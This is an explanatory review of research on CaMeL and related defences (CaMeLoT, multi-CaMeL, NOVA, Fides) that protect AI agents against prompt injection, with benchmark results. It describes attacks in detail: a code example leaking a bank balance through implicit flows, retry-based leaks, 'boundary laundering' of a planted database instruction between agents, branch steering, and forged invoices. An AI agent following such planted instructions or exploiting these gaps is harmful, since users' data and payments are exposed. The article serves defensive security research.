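These interruptions should be compared with the checks that a user of an undefended agent would need for similar protection. That user would have to review every payment and outgoing email, whereas CaMeL asks for approval only when its policies cannot clear a call. Utility scores don't count the checks that CaMeL avoids.

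## What can still go wrong, and does the design work for other kinds of agent?

CaMeL's policies can only be as reliable as the tags they check. Garby and colleagues found that the interpreter sometimes leaves a value with the wrong tag.

### Leaks in the tracking

CaMeL blocks a direct leak of the user's bank balance, such as an email sent only if the balance is above some threshold. But a program can get around this by setting a variable first. This is a simplified version of Garby and colleagues' example:

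```python
rich = True
if balance <= threshold:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(to="stranger@example.com", subject="rich!")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the program skips the line `rich = False`, so `rich` keeps the public tag it got on the first line. Nothing in the last condition is tagged secret, so the interpreter sends the email. If the balance is lower, no email goes out, so the stranger learns which side of the threshold the balance is on. The leak occurs because the interpreter changes a variable's tag only when it runs an assignment, and here the secret determines whether the assignment runs. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s.

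The same gap affects trust. Suppose a program sets a payment to $100 and lowers it to $80 if an email mentions a discount. If the email doesn't mention one, the $100 keeps its trusted tag, even though the email's author influenced the amount.

The second leak comes from retries. When a program fails, a loop outside the interpreter gets a new one from the P-LLM, and nothing tracks tags in that loop. Suppose a program tries to send an email only if the balance is above $1,000. The policy blocks the email, but the failure reveals that the balance is above $1,000. The next program starts with clean tags and can test $2,000. Most information-flow systems allow a leak of one yes-or-no answer per run, but repeated retries could reveal the whole balance.

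Stealing a secret in either way requires a particular kind of program, and text planted in an email can't make the P-LLM write one. These leaks therefore matter most if the P-LLM itself is unreliable or the user has pasted in malicious text. Garby and colleagues mention another flaw that seems more likely to affect ordinary programs. If a program inserts an untrusted value into text, as in "Dear {name}", the interpreter treats that value as trusted.

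### A stricter standard

Garby and colleagues' own language rules out such flaws because it guarantees noninterference, a stricter property than control-flow integrity. For example, a forged invoice that triggers a payment already in the plan violates noninterference but not control-flow integrity.

Control-flow integrity can offer little protection when a plan is too broad. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policy checks off, CaMeL's P-LLM wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. Anyone who controlled the file could therefore trigger any of these tool calls without departing from the plan. Two attacks succeeded this way in Garby and colleagues' tests. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

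Noninterference also limits what an agent can do, because many useful tasks require it to act on untrusted data. Garby and colleagues' agent therefore lets the P-LLM mark certain values as trusted when it writes the program, before it has seen any of them. Without this option, utility on the banking suite fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5, though with only 16 tasks the margins of error are wide.

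The option also explains the only two successful attacks on their agent. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't help much, since the user wanted the agent to obey the file.

### Checking the whole plan

CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, but some rules apply to the whole task. For example, a company might require an agent to resolve or escalate every security incident ticket it opens. Checking individual calls can't enforce this rule, because the agent breaks it by failing to make a call.

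Checking each call only when the program reaches it also wastes work. If disconnecting a computer from the network requires human approval and the program has no approval step, CaMeL detects the omission only when the program tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long investigation.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs. It first turns the program into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the steps between them. For each point, it records which tool the program calls, which tools it has already called and whether the arguments come from untrusted data. It doesn't evaluate conditions, so it treats both branches of every "if" as possible and assumes a loop may stop after any number of rounds.

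A standard tool called a model checker then tests the map against rules in temporal logic. The ticket rule looks like this:

AG(create ticket → AF(resolve ticket or escalate ticket))

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". If the program breaks a rule, the model checker returns a path that breaks it, and CaMeLoT describes that path to the P-LLM so that it can repair the program. A program that passes still goes through CaMeL's usual checks when it runs.

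Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The other six depend on facts available only during the run, such as who can read a file. They also ran both systems on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 tasks, the program did not do what the user wanted under either system. The two systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, allowing 42 programs and blocking 17.

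They then wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had designed the cases to exceed what CaMeL's policies can express, so the result is weak evidence of how often real plans would break such rules.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request and use them to reject a plan that is harmless but leaves out what the user asked for. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks. Mistakes in the other 12 could lead CaMeLoT to block a good plan or allow an incomplete one.

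### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but many systems use an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among specialised agents. The orchestrator calls these agents as tools, and each one treats the orchestrator as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a system is safe if every agent uses CaMeL.

In one example, the user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The orchestrator gets the data from a database agent, has its Q-LLM summarise it and passes the summary to a notification agent. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

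The first two agents behave correctly, because each one's P-LLM has already written its program and doesn't see the planted text. But the orchestrator's program builds an instruction for the notification agent by joining "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" to the summary. The notification agent's P-LLM treats the whole instruction, including the attacker's part, as a trusted request from its user. It writes a program that sends the Slack message and then emails the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another.

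They also prove that the problem arises in any system where agents can pass tool results to one another, if there are at least two agents and one has a tool that returns untrusted data. If that agent can call another, it can put the data into the instruction it sends. Otherwise, it can return the data to the agent that called it, which can put the data into the instruction for a second call. In either case, some user request will let untrusted data shape an agent's plan, though the proof doesn't cover how common such requests are.

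Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries the instruction, which the receiving P-LLM reads, and the other carries data, which the receiving agent's program can use but its P-LLM never reads. The orchestrator would write "Send the provided summary to Julie via Slack" as the instruction and pass the summary itself as data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its tags when it moves between agents. This repair relies on CaMeL's interpreter, so the missed conditions that Garby and colleagues found could still let some untrusted data into an instruction.

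To test the repair, Peters-Gill and colleagues split the tools in each AgentDojo suite among two to four agents and added an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks on each model and setup, with no security policies. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
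| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on each agent, and every attack that succeeded was a case of boundary laundering. The average success rate of 0.2% probably understates the danger, because these were AgentDojo's standard attacks and an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it.

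Peters-Gill and colleagues measured utility on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four other agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They excluded 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written, leaving 112. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered utility by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two, differences small enough to be due to chance.

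Most failures happened because the orchestrator had to plan before seeing any data. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for similar ones instead. The orchestrator had already written its program, which used the substitute data without detecting the mismatch.

The repair covers systems in which each agent is called by only one other agent. It would need further work to cover agents that talk as equals or share a memory.

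### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL is hard to apply to agents that operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A tool such as `send_email` does the same thing every time, but a click at a given position might open a file or delete it, depending on what is on the screen. These agents normally look at a new screenshot after every action, but CaMeL's P-LLM can't look at screenshots because they can contain an attacker's text.

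Foerster and colleagues found that the P-LLM can still plan such tasks if it prepares for many possible screens in advance. For example, it can write one branch for a screen with a cookie notice and another for a screen without one. In their method, NOVA, the program repeatedly has a quarantined model describe the screen, checks the description against the expected screen, and then acts or takes a fallback branch. The P-LLM's standing prompt includes instructions for common situations, such as a browser that is already open.

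The resulting programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. They had about four times as many lines and ten times as many branches as CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo. About half of each plan was fallbacks that went unused in a given run.

Foerster and colleagues tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They gave the agent several independent attempts at each task and counted the task as complete if any attempt succeeded.

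| Screen-reading model | Tasks | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 339 | 15.0% | 22.7% | not tested |

The first three rows appear to cover only tasks that the same model had solved without CaMeL. These rows are the basis for the paper's headline claim that the agent keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The agent needs five attempts to reach that figure and keeps 28.4% with one. Using the best of five assumes that somebody can tell which attempt worked, and on a real computer the failed attempts might already have changed files or sent messages.

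The paper also reports that small models improved by up to 19% with CaMeL, but this figure compares three attempts with CaMeL to what seems to be one attempt without it. With one attempt each, CaMeL's score would be slightly lower than the undefended agent's.

The branches helped, though. CaMeL with NOVA completed 58.3% of the 60 UI-TARS tasks in three attempts, while a plain version without NOVA completed 18.3%. The choice of screen-reading model made little difference on those tasks, which suggests that the P-LLM's planning matters most and that better planners would raise the scores.

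### Branch steering

A plan with many branches gives an attacker more to choose from. In branch steering, false data makes the agent take a harmful branch that is already in its plan. For example, the plan may include a step for closing cookie notices. If the screen-reading model mistakes an advertisement for a cookie notice, the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's website. The agent never leaves its plan, so control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this.

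CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to agents that click on a screen, because a click can't be checked against a policy without information about what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues instead tried two kinds of cross-check. One compared the screenshot with the web page's underlying code, and the other used a second model to confirm the first one's answer. The checks stopped some attacks, but both types of attack the researchers built could get past them. One type succeeded even when the checks were so strict that they often flagged harmless pages.

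The attacker is still limited to actions in the plan. Sending the agent to the wrong website may take only one false answer, while misdirecting a bank transfer would probably take several consistent ones. Branch steering can also happen without screens. The forged invoice is a simple example, and multi-CaMeL allows it too.

### Planning one step at a time

Like CaMeL, Microsoft's Fides separates planning from untrusted data, but it doesn't fix the whole plan in advance. Its planner chooses one action, receives part of the result and then chooses the next, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Fides labels data much as CaMeL does. It shows the planner the trusted parts of a result, such as a system-generated date, and replaces the untrusted parts with variable names.

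The planner can ask a quarantined model about a hidden value or read the value itself. If it reads untrusted text, Fides treats everything the planner does afterwards as untrusted, and the policies block actions with serious consequences. A policy can make an exception for a yes-or-no answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. The planner could then learn that an email requests a meeting and create the calendar event without reading the email.

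Fides offers a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It stops secret data from flowing directly to places outsiders can read, but someone who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the secret. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee because, they argue, full noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible action once the agent had read something secret.

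On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Fides completed between 41.0% and 59.0% of the tasks in each suite with its policies on. Overall, it completed about 52% of tasks, close to the 53.6% that the CaMeL researchers reported for the same model, although the two teams used different policies. Three attacks succeeded by AgentDojo's criteria, but Costa and colleagues checked them by hand and found that none had broken a policy. Using a stronger planner, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%.

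Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides to operate a computer. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, it completed 33.3% in one attempt and 66.7% in five, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for CaMeL. But Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many. Fides sends the planner the full history again at every step, whereas CaMeL calls the planner once, so planning in advance uses far fewer tokens on long tasks.

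According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Fides is now available in Agent Framework, the company's released toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also described prototypes that add this kind of tracking to agents based on its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot CLI.
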